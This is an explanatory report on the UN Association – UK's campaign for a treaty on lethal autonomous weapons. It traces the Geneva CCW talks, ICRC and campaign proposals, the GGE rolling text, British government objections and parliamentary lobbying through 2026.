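# UNA-UK's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva and at the UN General Assembly

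## Who is campaigning, and what treaty do they want Britain to support?

The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) is a British membership organisation that works for a stronger United Nations and active British involvement in it. Since 2013 it has campaigned on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. UN documents call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and campaigners usually call them "killer robots". UNA-UK wants the British government to support a legally binding instrument on these weapons, meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. British governments have so far declined, chiefly because they consider existing law sufficient.

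UNA-UK has individual members and local groups, and it belongs to several coalitions. On this subject it works mainly through the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the UK Campaign), whose coordinator it hosts, as UNA-UK explained in *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*. The coalition consists of British NGOs, technology experts and academics. According to the UK Campaign's *Submission to the 2020 Integrated Review* (2020), which UNA-UK sent to the government on the coalition's behalf, five organisations then made up its steering committee:

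- UNA-UK
- Amnesty International UK
- Article 36, which takes its name from the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons
- Drone Wars UK, which researches armed drones
- the UK section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

The submission came with a caveat that individual members might not endorse every point, so UNA-UK does not necessarily share every position the UK Campaign takes.

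People from the same five organisations, including Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK, signed a letter to the government (Cole, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022). They welcomed a "productive relationship" with officials and acknowledged that the government's aims overlapped significantly with their own. The UK Campaign also runs an informal group for parliamentarians from the four biggest British parties, and UNA-UK provides the group's contact address.

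The UK Campaign is the British chapter of a global coalition, Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2013), a leading member, announced the global campaign in April 2013 and noted that several of the groups behind it had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Stop Killer Robots now has more than 300 member organisations. The two coalitions overlap considerably. Article 36 has sat on both steering committees, and Drone Wars UK describes itself in *Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'* as a founder member of both.

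### Two forums with different rules

Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states that supported opening treaty negotiations in September 2026, including 70 CCW parties, a clear majority. Two months later the CCW held its Review Conference, where the parties decide on future work. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled.

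The campaign has a precedent in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties adopted a protocol in 1995 that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. When the first formal Geneva talks on autonomous weapons opened, UNA-UK cited that protocol as proof that banning inhumane weapons in advance was "a tried and tested route". The comparison has weakened since. UNA-UK wrote at the time that killer robots did not yet exist, but in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* said that armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The comparison is also inexact because a blinding laser is a single kind of weapon with a single effect, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, including some that navies have relied on for decades.

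States may be able to get around the veto within the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 of the convention allows a state or group of states to propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority of the parties (currently at least 65) agrees, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference that any state may attend.

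Every UN member has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly in New York, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of Russia, the United States or any other state. The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. In an *Open Letter* to the then foreign secretary, James Cleverly, UNA-UK and other British organisations urged the government to act in the forum "where all states are represented".

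UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states. In resolution 80/57, for instance, the Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions in attack. States already had those duties, and the resolution added none. However, the Assembly can show how many states support a proposal, or vote to open its own treaty talks.

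### What the treaty would contain

In *Killer robots*, UNA-UK asks the government to publicly support a new global treaty that would "prohibit weapons from operating without meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the campaign's standard for how far people must understand and limit what a weapon does. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, Stop Killer Robots said that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of such control, so an officer who pressed the launch button with no real idea of what the weapon might strike would not meet the standard.

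UNA-UK has endorsed a "two-tier approach", which combines a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) with rules for the others. It is not seeking a ban on every autonomous weapon, although campaigners' use of the term "killer robots" can give that impression. UNA-UK applies the term to systems that select and engage targets without the need for meaningful human control, a narrower class than those that do so without human intervention. A weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention can still be under meaningful control if its users know what it will attack and keep it within tight limits. The campaign wants such weapons to be regulated.

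The global campaign also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch cites the risk of algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity when a machine selects a person for attack. For weapons that would not be prohibited, Stop Killer Robots urged states to keep all the provisions on human control in the draft before them in Geneva. These include limits on a weapon's types of target, duration and area of operation, and number of attacks, as well as a way for people to deactivate it in time.

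The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, has a very similar proposal. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, the ICRC said its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Its proposal would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and would restrict the rest by target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

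The ICRC turned this into treaty language in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The proposed ban covers any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any system whose target profile represents people in some other way. A target profile is the set of features the weapon is built to look for. One practical reason for the ban was that the ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not put civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender at significant risk. Another was that it expected the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

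Its second clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. IHL also allows attacks on ordinary objects that become military through their use, but the ICRC worries that this status can change quickly. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that is a lawful target while carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. A weapon already in the air may not detect the change.

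The two proposals differ mainly in emphasis. The ICRC's first prohibition depends on whether users can predict a weapon's effects, which testing can at least partly establish. Meaningful human control is broader and harder to define, and the campaign intends it to be. Stop Killer Robots has complained that as the talks concentrated on legal compliance, states risked playing down the wider importance of human control over force.

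### The rolling text

The Geneva draft came from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discussed autonomous weapons under a three-year mandate that ended in September 2026. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive versions of a "rolling text" with elements for a possible instrument. The group deliberately left open whether that instrument would be binding.

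The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has pointed out that the description excludes software that recommends targets to a human who then decides on the attack.

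The main duties in the December text are these:

- **Prohibitions.** States may not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. They may not use any system whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, or direct one at civilians.
- **Human judgement and control.** States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters and make sure that people can deactivate it in time.
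- **Preparation.** States should carry out legal reviews, test the weapon in realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce bias in its data.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility stays with states and individuals, who cannot transfer it to a machine.

Much of this is close to what the campaign wants, but there are two large gaps. The text does not ban anti-personnel systems, and it does not explicitly ban systems that lack human control, saying only that states "should" ensure such control. Human Rights Watch objected to both omissions and added that the existing prohibitions "largely reiterate" international humanitarian law. That criticism seems fair, because the prohibitions add little to states' existing obligations. The practical limits on duration and area would be new, but they are also in the weaker "should" wording.

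The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 after cutting the text. It removed the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to IHL. It also dropped the language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which had disappeared from an earlier rolling text and returned in the July draft. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the changes. The ICRC had protested that the July draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

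### Three weapons compared

None of these documents discusses the three weapons below, so the entries are inferences from the wording.

| Weapon | The campaign | ICRC | Rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defence gun | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |
| Loitering munition that seeks armoured vehicles | Regulate; prohibit if people cannot meaningfully control it | Regulate; prohibit if unpredictable | Regulate; prohibit uses with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit |
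| Drone that selects people by face or appearance | Prohibit | Prohibit | Leave open |

A ship's missile-defence gun is an autonomous weapon under all of these definitions. The crew switches it on, its radar picks out an incoming missile, and it fires before a person could react. Nobody in this debate needs to ban it, because it guards a small area around the ship, the crew can turn it off, and a missile is a military object by nature.

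The September 2026 report makes the gun's status less certain. It describes a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and a missile has nobody aboard, so on a narrow reading the rules would not cover the gun at all. But the wording refers to what a system is *capable* of, which Aurel Sari argues broadens the scope significantly (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A gun that can hit a missile can probably hit a piloted aircraft too.

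A loitering munition circles an area until its sensors find something that matches its target profile, then dives into it. If the profile describes an armoured vehicle, the ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply, even though there are people inside. The important question is how the weapon is used. Flying it for twenty minutes over a known tank column is very different from flying it for two days over farmland where tractors and refugees are moving. The second use could fall under a prohibition in all three schemes, because nobody could say with confidence what the munition would hit. If its makers widened the profile to include lorries or buses, the ICRC's clause on military objectives by nature would rule out those targets, but the final GGE text has no equivalent limit.

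The rolling text falls furthest short of the campaign's demands in its treatment of drones that hunt people. The campaign and the ICRC would both prohibit such a drone, even if it could recognise one enemy commander without error. Under the rolling text, a state could not use one against civilians or indiscriminately, but a government that claimed its drone could tell a soldier from a farmer and recognise a surrender would break no specific rule by using it. The December version recommended, but did not require, restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", which on a strict reading excludes human beings.

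Calls for a ban have continued since the GGE ended. On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Review Conference closed, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a call to again take up a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

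## Why have British governments declined to support a treaty, and how does the campaign reply?

British policy on autonomous weapons is based on a short annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper on military AI. The ministry said it was "not acceptable" for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets "without context-appropriate human involvement". It added that using such a weapon could not satisfy international humanitarian law, and that Britain had no "fully autonomous" weapons and did not intend to develop any.

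How much autonomy the policy allows depends largely on what counts as "context-appropriate" human involvement. The ministry said that a person could supervise the weapon in real time, or could set its operating limits in advance and let it work within them. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react. Nobody would approve each shot, so the policy allows some weapons that count as autonomous under the UN description.

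Britain's statement that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons therefore rules out less than it seems to. The UK Government's later submission to the UN, *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, defines such weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. The ministry judges what involvement is appropriate, so it also decides which weapons the phrase covers.

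The UK Government later said in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that a battle at sea might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment. It also counted testing, training and investigations after an attack as forms of human involvement.

In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, members of the UK Campaign welcomed parts of the 2022 policy. The ministry had accepted that there was a line machines should not cross, and it had dropped an older definition that covered only systems able to understand "higher level command intent", which may never exist. But they complained that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". The ministry had not mentioned limits on how long a weapon may operate or over how wide an area, or whether its users must understand what will trigger it. It had also expressed no particular concern about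 weapons that fire on people. The ministry had an AI ethics panel, whose members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, but by its own account the panel played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

Some members of the campaign's parliamentary group then met the minister and officials, and peers followed up with nine written questions. The Bishop of Oxford asked for an assurance that humans would supervise British weapons at the point of any decision to take a human life (HL2032, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons*, 2022). He also asked what assessment the government had made of the ethics of targeting humans (HL2031). The government replied to HL2031 that it was "very aware of the ethical concerns" about potential misuse (Parallel Parliament). UNA-UK pointed out that ministers had neither given the assurance nor said they had made an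 assessment.

### Whether existing law is enough

The bishop then asked in HL2033, using the government's own language, whether it would support a two-tier treaty that banned weapons without context-appropriate human involvement and regulated the others. The government said no in its answer, also on Parallel Parliament, because IHL "already provides a robust, principle-based framework" for all weapons. Officials told the UN that there was "no gap" in how IHL applies to autonomy, citing the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the duty to provide commanders with legal advisers. These duties apply to any technology, so the government does not think the law has to change when a new one appears.

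Alexi Drew of the ICRC answered this argument at a parliamentary roundtable chaired by Melanie Ward MP on 4 February 2025. According to UNA-UK, Drew agreed that there was no gap in the law but saw a significant gap in its interpretation, which had led to permissive uses. For example, two states could accept the duty to take precautions in attack and still set very different limits on how long a munition may search for targets.

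Drew accepted the government's literal claim but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. British officials partly agree with Drew, since they have proposed that states write an "authoritative statement" of how IHL applies to these weapons. Both sides think the general principles need spelling out, but they disagree about whether the result should be binding. Drew's point does not settle that disagreement, because a voluntary manual could also bring interpretations closer together among states acting in good faith, although a state could ignore it without breaking any new obligation.

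With its proposed ban on weapons that target people, however, the campaign wants to change the law rather than clarify it. Even if ministers are right that IHL covers such weapons, that does not answer the objection that a machine should not select a person to kill. UNA-UK made this point in 2022, when it argued that it was not enough to say that IHL does not yet prohibit these weapons.

### The problem of definitions

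The government's second objection in HL2033 was that states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, so a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems". UNA-UK called this a mischaracterisation, because negotiations would be meant to develop common definitions and rules. It added that the ministry would have to define unacceptable systems for its own purposes anyway.

A House of Lords committee took up the question in 2023. Its report on AI in weapon systems, *Proceed with Caution*, found that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to form policy and take a full part in international talks. Written evidence had warned that an overly narrow definition could soon be out of date, but the committee believed that a "future-proofed definition" was possible, as UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* records. It proposed two:

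- A "fully" autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.
- A "partially" autonomous weapon has varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement.

The committee also called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument", with Britain as a leader in the effort. Ministers replied by restating their confidence in IHL and the CCW, and refused to adopt the committee's definitions. The Government said that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called "a threat to UK Defence interests" at a time of Russian aggression in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was about what a system could do, regardless of how people controlled it. A ban based on that wording might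 include a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously.

The objection about control raises a real drafting problem. The ship's missile-defence gun fits the committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but even the campaign would regulate the gun rather than ban it. A two-tier treaty can deal with this because the definition would determine only which weapons the treaty covers, and the prohibitions would apply to a smaller group of them.

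The objection about a "threat" does more to weaken the government's own case, because it makes the reasoning circular. In 2022 ministers said they could not support a treaty without an agreed definition, but in 2024 they declined to adopt a definition because it might encourage a treaty.

The complaint about "undefined systems" has since weakened. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on a description, though nothing was final until everything was agreed. Three months earlier, 42 states had called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It is still hard to say where a weapon system begins and ends. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, told a later roundtable that a decision may be spread across several systems,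 from software on a drone to data processing in the cloud. It is then unclear which of them is the weapon. Negotiators can probably work around this, as they have with imprecise terms in other treaties, but the problem supports the government's claim that the task is difficult.

### Research and the protection of civilians

HL2033 also warned that a ban "could severely impact legitimate research and development". In 2024 ministers added that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain such research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. Officials have also told the UN that autonomous systems could protect civilians better by making military decisions more timely and improving the evidence and analysis behind them.

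UNA-UK replied with a comparison to autonomous ships. Responding to another Lords committee, the government had said it would legislate for remotely piloted and autonomous vessels "when parliamentary time allows", to stop regulatory hurdles from slowing innovation. UNA-UK said this was "wholly at odds" with the government's warning that new law on weapons would hold back technology.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks new law always slows innovation, but the two laws would have different purposes. The government wanted a shipping law to remove obstacles to a technology it hoped to encourage, whereas a weapons treaty would prohibit some systems and restrict others. Parliament could also amend a shipping law without the agreement of other states, which a treaty amendment would require. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a closer comparison, because it banned one use of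 lasers and left armies free to use them for other purposes, such as measuring distances.

The campaign's better argument is that clear rules help developers. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, told the Lords in May 2022 that British industry needed regulation as guidance. Minor (2024), writing for Article 36, made the same case in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*. UNA-UK also cites wide support for regulation among technology leaders, though civilian software companies have much less to lose from a weapons treaty than arms manufacturers do.

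The UN submission contains no trial results or battlefield data to show that autonomy protects civilians. It may protect them in some cases, but the treaty the campaign wants would still allow most of these. A system that helps a commander check a target, or a munition that attacks only tanks within a small area, could remain lawful. The conflict is over weapons that target people. If a machine could one day tell a soldier from a civilian more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old can, a ban would give up that benefit. The campaign replies partly that such reliability is a long way off. It also argues from human dignity, an objection that would apply even if the machine never made a mistake, and ministers have not engaged with this argument.

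### Good practice instead of a treaty

At the Geneva talks in 2023, several speakers argued that voluntary measures to reduce risk were no substitute for a treaty. The UK Government's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures* argued, conversely, that a treaty could not replace such measures, because states needed to regulate fast-moving technology in a way "tailored to the relevant technology, concept and manner of use". Britain wanted states to collect good practice on weapons reviews, human-machine interaction and risk, and to produce a manual.

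The campaign does not object to a manual. In its 2022 reaction, the UK Campaign called voluntary measures useful for documenting good practice and building confidence, but insufficient to protect civilians. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* warned that without new law, the armies that use autonomous weapons will set the standard by their own behaviour, and competition could lower it.

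The British delegation weakened its statement by adding that good practice would not rule out a treaty and that a treaty would still need good practice to put it into effect, which is an argument for having both.

Another worry is that a treaty would become obsolete. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School has suggested writing rules around principles such as human control and accountability, without listing prohibited technologies. This would help a treaty last, but states could disagree about what very general principles require, which was Drew's complaint about existing law. Limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, like those in the Geneva rolling text, seem a sensible middle course because they are specific enough to constrain a commander and do not depend on how the software works.

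Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a government follows its own good practice. UNA-UK has criticised Britain for not publishing its weapons reviews. The Ministry of Defence has since issued more detailed internal rules in JSP 936 (2024), which its paper *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes as part of its approach to responsible AI. UNA-UK reports that critics think JSP 936 pays too little attention to civilian protection.

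### Consensus or a treaty among the willing

In November 2025 an MP asked whether the Foreign Office supported treaty negotiations in 2027. The minister Stephen Doughty did not say yes or no in his reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He said the CCW was the appropriate forum. It was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", and its conclusions would therefore have "the most meaningful impact". In the UN submission, officials called the consensus rule "crucial" because any rules would need to apply to all the countries developing such weapons, so those countries would need to negotiate them.

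The government's most serious argument is that a treaty binding Britain but not Russia could put British forces at a disadvantage. It would also do little for civilians if the armies most likely to use the weapons stayed outside it.

But taking part in negotiations does not commit a state to obeying the rules that result. A new CCW protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, even if every party had agreed to its text. CCW parties adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003, for example, but Britain ratified it only in November 2024, according to the UK Government's *Working paper* (2025). Consensus lets Russia help write the rules and gives it the power to block them, but does not commit it to following them.

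Article 36 said in 2023 that Russia had used the rule to veto, in effect, anything beyond a few days of talks each year. Article 36 preferred the General Assembly, which is at least more inclusive, with 193 members to the CCW's 128 parties. The government has never treated the CCW as the only place to discuss military AI. According to UNA-UK, the government's 2022 answer to HL2087 listed NATO, UNESCO and the Council of Europe among the forums in which it worked with partners. UNA-UK urged the government to join treaty discussions wherever they took place.

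Both sides could cite the outcome of the November 2026 Review Conference in support of their position. The parties agreed on further work, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement.

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, argued at the February 2025 roundtable for going ahead without the opponents. He had helped create the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In UNA-UK's account, he acknowledged that some Western states hesitated to proceed without Russia and China, but warned that delay would make regulation harder as the weapons spread, possibly to terrorist groups. Panellists suggested holding talks outside the UN or finding a single state to sponsor the process.

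Such a treaty would bind its members' own forces and could give them a common standard for what they buy and export. Minor believes it would also influence "all states' calculations and behaviour", including those of states that stayed out. That is possible, but it is more a hope than a finding. The nuclear ban treaty is a discouraging precedent, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It is also hard to see how a treaty on autonomous weapons would keep autonomous drones from terrorists if the largest manufacturers remained outside it.

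The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are more encouraging for the campaign. The United States, Russia and China never joined either one, yet Britain belongs to both, and said in its 2025 working paper that it would continue to urge other states to join. That makes it hard for Britain to argue that arms treaties are worthless without the great powers. But British officials also wrote in the paper that the CCW's own landmine protocol had become more relevant, as more states would soon be bound by "its provisions only". Several European countries bordering Russia were then leaving the mine ban, which suggests that members of a treaty without Russia may leave it if they no longer feel safe.

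How much a treaty would restrict Britain depends on its terms. If it prohibited only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, Britain would give up only what it has already renounced. A ban on targeting people, or the ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, would go further, and the fear that a treaty would restrain Britain but not other states is more reasonable in those cases.

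### What changed under Labour

Labour came to power in July 2024 having made promises that seemed to favour the campaign. John Healey, who became defence secretary, had said in opposition that he would lead moves at the UN to negotiate new arms controls for AI. Minor asked the new government to stop calling a treaty a threat and to support negotiations through the General Assembly. That September, Keir Starmer told the Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules".

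The next month, Lord Browne asked the government whether this meant it supported a treaty. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied by referring to the existing Geneva talks, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons*. In opposition, Coaker had demanded an unequivocal commitment to human oversight of AI. Article 36 later complained, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, of a striking gap between Starmer's rhetoric and Britain's conduct.

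Neither Doughty's answer nor the working paper of the same month repeats the earlier claims that a treaty would threaten British defence, ban undefined systems or damage research. Labour ministers have not openly withdrawn these claims, but they have relied mainly on arguments about the choice of forum and IHL. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told the Commons in June 2025 that compliance with IHL was "absolutely essential", according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. In its account of the February roundtable, UNA-UK had identified "early signs" of a shift in Starmer's speech. Doughty's answer nine months later suggests that the shift was mostly in language.

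The 2025 Strategic Defence Review gave autonomous systems a large place in Britain's future forces. It also warned that competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing such weapons. The previous government had made much the same argument. UNA-UK reported that Markus Campbell-Savours, the Labour MP who chaired a second Westminster roundtable later that year, objected that the review did not explain how Britain would ensure its own standards. The panel broadly agreed that current frameworks were inadequate, which is not surprising, since the all-party parliamentary group for human rights hosted the event with the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

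Andy Bailey of the UK Campaign illustrated the danger to civilians with Gospel and Lavender, systems that reportedly use personal data to give people "strike scores". These examples fit poorly with a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the description in the Geneva text does not cover software that recommends a target to a human. The panel also discussed the related case of an operator who has only seconds to approve a target, and all its members agreed that this was not meaningful control. Under the 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence would judge that case.

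## How did the campaign press Britain over the Geneva talks, and what did Britain do there?

British diplomats in Geneva act on instructions from London, so UNA-UK and its partners put most of their effort into lobbying the ministers who give those instructions. They wrote to the government before important sessions, published extracts from the replies, and briefed sympathetic MPs and peers.

### Letters and replies, 2017 to 2021

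Just before the GGE's first formal session in November 2017, UNA-UK and Article 36 wrote to the British government about its definition of autonomous weapons, which then covered only weapons able to understand "higher-level intent". They thought this definition gave "a green light" to future weapons with far too much autonomy. UNA-UK also hoped that states would agree later that month to start negotiating a framework in 2018.

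The government replied on 8 December, probably in 2017. UNA-UK's page gives the year as 2018, but the letter concerned a session held in November 2017. Officials denied that the definition permitted such weapons. They said that existing law was sufficient, and that lethal autonomous weapons were probably illegal already because they could not satisfy the rules on proportionality and discrimination. This reassurance covered only weapons that fitted the British definition, but UNA-UK was worried about others, such as a munition that picks its own targets without understanding anybody's intent.

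After the April 2018 session, the government answered another joint letter by rejecting a ban. In August, 88 states met for a week of talks that ran until 1.15 on the morning of an unofficial sixth day. According to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed work on any new measure, even a political declaration. Britain took a milder position. It submitted a paper on human control that other delegations treated as a starting point, but said it was "not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate". The session's only recommendation was to go on exploring "options for an outcome".

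Britain's softer tone made little practical difference, because the consensus rule lets any state block negotiations, whether it opposes them or is just not ready for them. The five other states would have blocked them anyway. UNA-UK probably overstated support for a ban when it wrote that a majority of CCW states believed one was necessary. More than three years later, it counted only 67 countries that had explicitly called for a new legally binding instrument.

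Little is recorded about any direct contact between the campaign and the British delegation in Geneva. UNA-UK's account of the August session mentions side events run by civil society groups but no meeting with British diplomats, and it ends with a request for members to contact their MPs. The campaigners described a "productive relationship" with officials in their 2022 letter, so they had some contact, but the documented meetings took place in Britain.

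Before the Review Conference, then planned for November 2021, the UK Campaign urged the Defence Secretary to support a treaty. The Ministry of Defence replied that new technology could help armed forces comply with international humanitarian law and protect civilians, and that a binding instrument that hampered its legitimate development "would be counterproductive". UNA-UK asked the ministry to publish any research it had done on how a treaty would affect such technology. The request was reasonable, since the ministry had offered no evidence for its prediction.

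UNA-UK also told the government to plan for failure in Geneva. Britain at first disagreed with moving the talks on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN system, but later joined both processes and signed both treaties. Campaigners could therefore argue that a British refusal to negotiate outside the CCW might not be final.

The conference eventually met in December. UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* described a further appeal to the Defence Secretary, perhaps in the same letter, to put Britain on "the right side of history". It also named Britain, with the United States, India and Russia, among a small group that had used the consensus rule to block progress at the experts' meeting the week before. This was a harsher judgement than UNA-UK had made in 2018, though the article did not report what the British delegates had said.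 Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International gave the conference president a petition with more than 17,000 signatures, but the conference did not open treaty negotiations.

### The route through Parliament

Ministers must give some kind of answer to questions in Parliament, on the record, whereas delegates in Geneva can avoid awkward ones. The UK Campaign's parliamentary allies used this in the months around the 2021 conference. Alyn Smith, a Scottish National Party MP, had already called for a treaty in the Commons in December 2020. On 1 November 2021 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, made the same call in the Lords.

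According to Parallel Parliament, the minister told peers that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" and that it was better to focus on a weapon's effects. This drew a complaint that the reply put the government at odds with nearly 70 countries and thousands of scientists.

Three weeks later, on 23 November, the Lords debated an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill from Lord Browne. According to UNA-UK's summary, the amendment would have required a review of what AI in weapons meant for British forces and of Britain's role in international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. The second part of the review would have made ministers account to Parliament for their diplomacy in Geneva. Speakers used the UK Campaign's analysis to challenge the government's position, which the campaign thought had become more ambiguous that month. Browne withdrew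 the amendment, and the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society.

In January 2022 the Foreign Secretary became the first secretary of state to face an oral question on autonomous weapons in the Commons. The UK Campaign counted more than 20 parliamentary questions, 10 oral interventions and three events with parliamentarians from all the major parties in about two years. It called this a "huge increase" in scrutiny.

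These figures measure attention, not influence. The government kept its promise to engage, but its written answers in 2022 still rejected a treaty. The campaign had more success in getting Parliament to look further into the subject. It had hoped for a special Lords inquiry, and the Lords held one in 2023.

### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, along with other measures. The group had to work by consensus, and the parties left open what kind of instrument might result. They wanted a report in time for the Review Conference at the end of 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this mandate "a carefully crafted formula".

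The formula let states that disagreed about a treaty work on the same text. Supporters could treat the elements as a first draft of a protocol, while opponents could point out that "formulate" did not mean "negotiate" and that an instrument might turn out to be a political declaration. The group met for ten days each year, 30 in all, and from the second session of 2024 it worked through the Dutch chair's rolling text.

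The arrangement suited Britain because it could work to fulfil the mandate without committing to anything after 2026. According to Article 36, Lord Coaker relied on the mandate in his reply to Lord Browne in October 2024, saying Britain was "working constructively and proactively" to fulfil it.

Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions, recorded contributions from 49 countries at the March 2026 session. Britain ranked ninth by number of contributions, ahead of Canada, France and India, but the ranking does not show what Britain wanted from the text. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

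On 5 September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states calling for CCW negotiations to start from the chair's draft. Britain did not join the statement, although 16 other NATO members did, including France and Germany, according to a list published by Article 36.

Article 36 called joining the statement "a very low level of ask", and the wording supports that view. The statement referred to "an instrument" without saying it had to be binding, kept the talks in the forum Britain preferred, and did not mention a ban on anti-personnel weapons. Article 36 contrasted Britain's silence with its readiness to lead a joint statement in New York that May defending the Geneva process.

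By signing, Britain would have conceded that the time for discussion was over, and it might have found it harder to go on arguing that IHL needed only clarification. But so many allies signed that the demands of NATO membership do not easily explain why Britain did not.

Britain set out its view in a working paper it submitted that November (United Kingdom, 2025). It praised the rolling text and said there had been "a significant step change" in the level of discussion. It wanted to use the text as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations", particularly on how to characterise the weapons and apply IHL to them. In a rival paper submitted to the same meeting, 44 states described the text as a basis for negotiations. The parties spent the meeting on administration and procedure, which Britain said was disappointing, so neither paper led to a decision.

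### The last GGE sessions, 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the mandate's final year. Automated Decision Research counted 46 states in favour at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the March session, partly through a statement by the African Group. Four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76.

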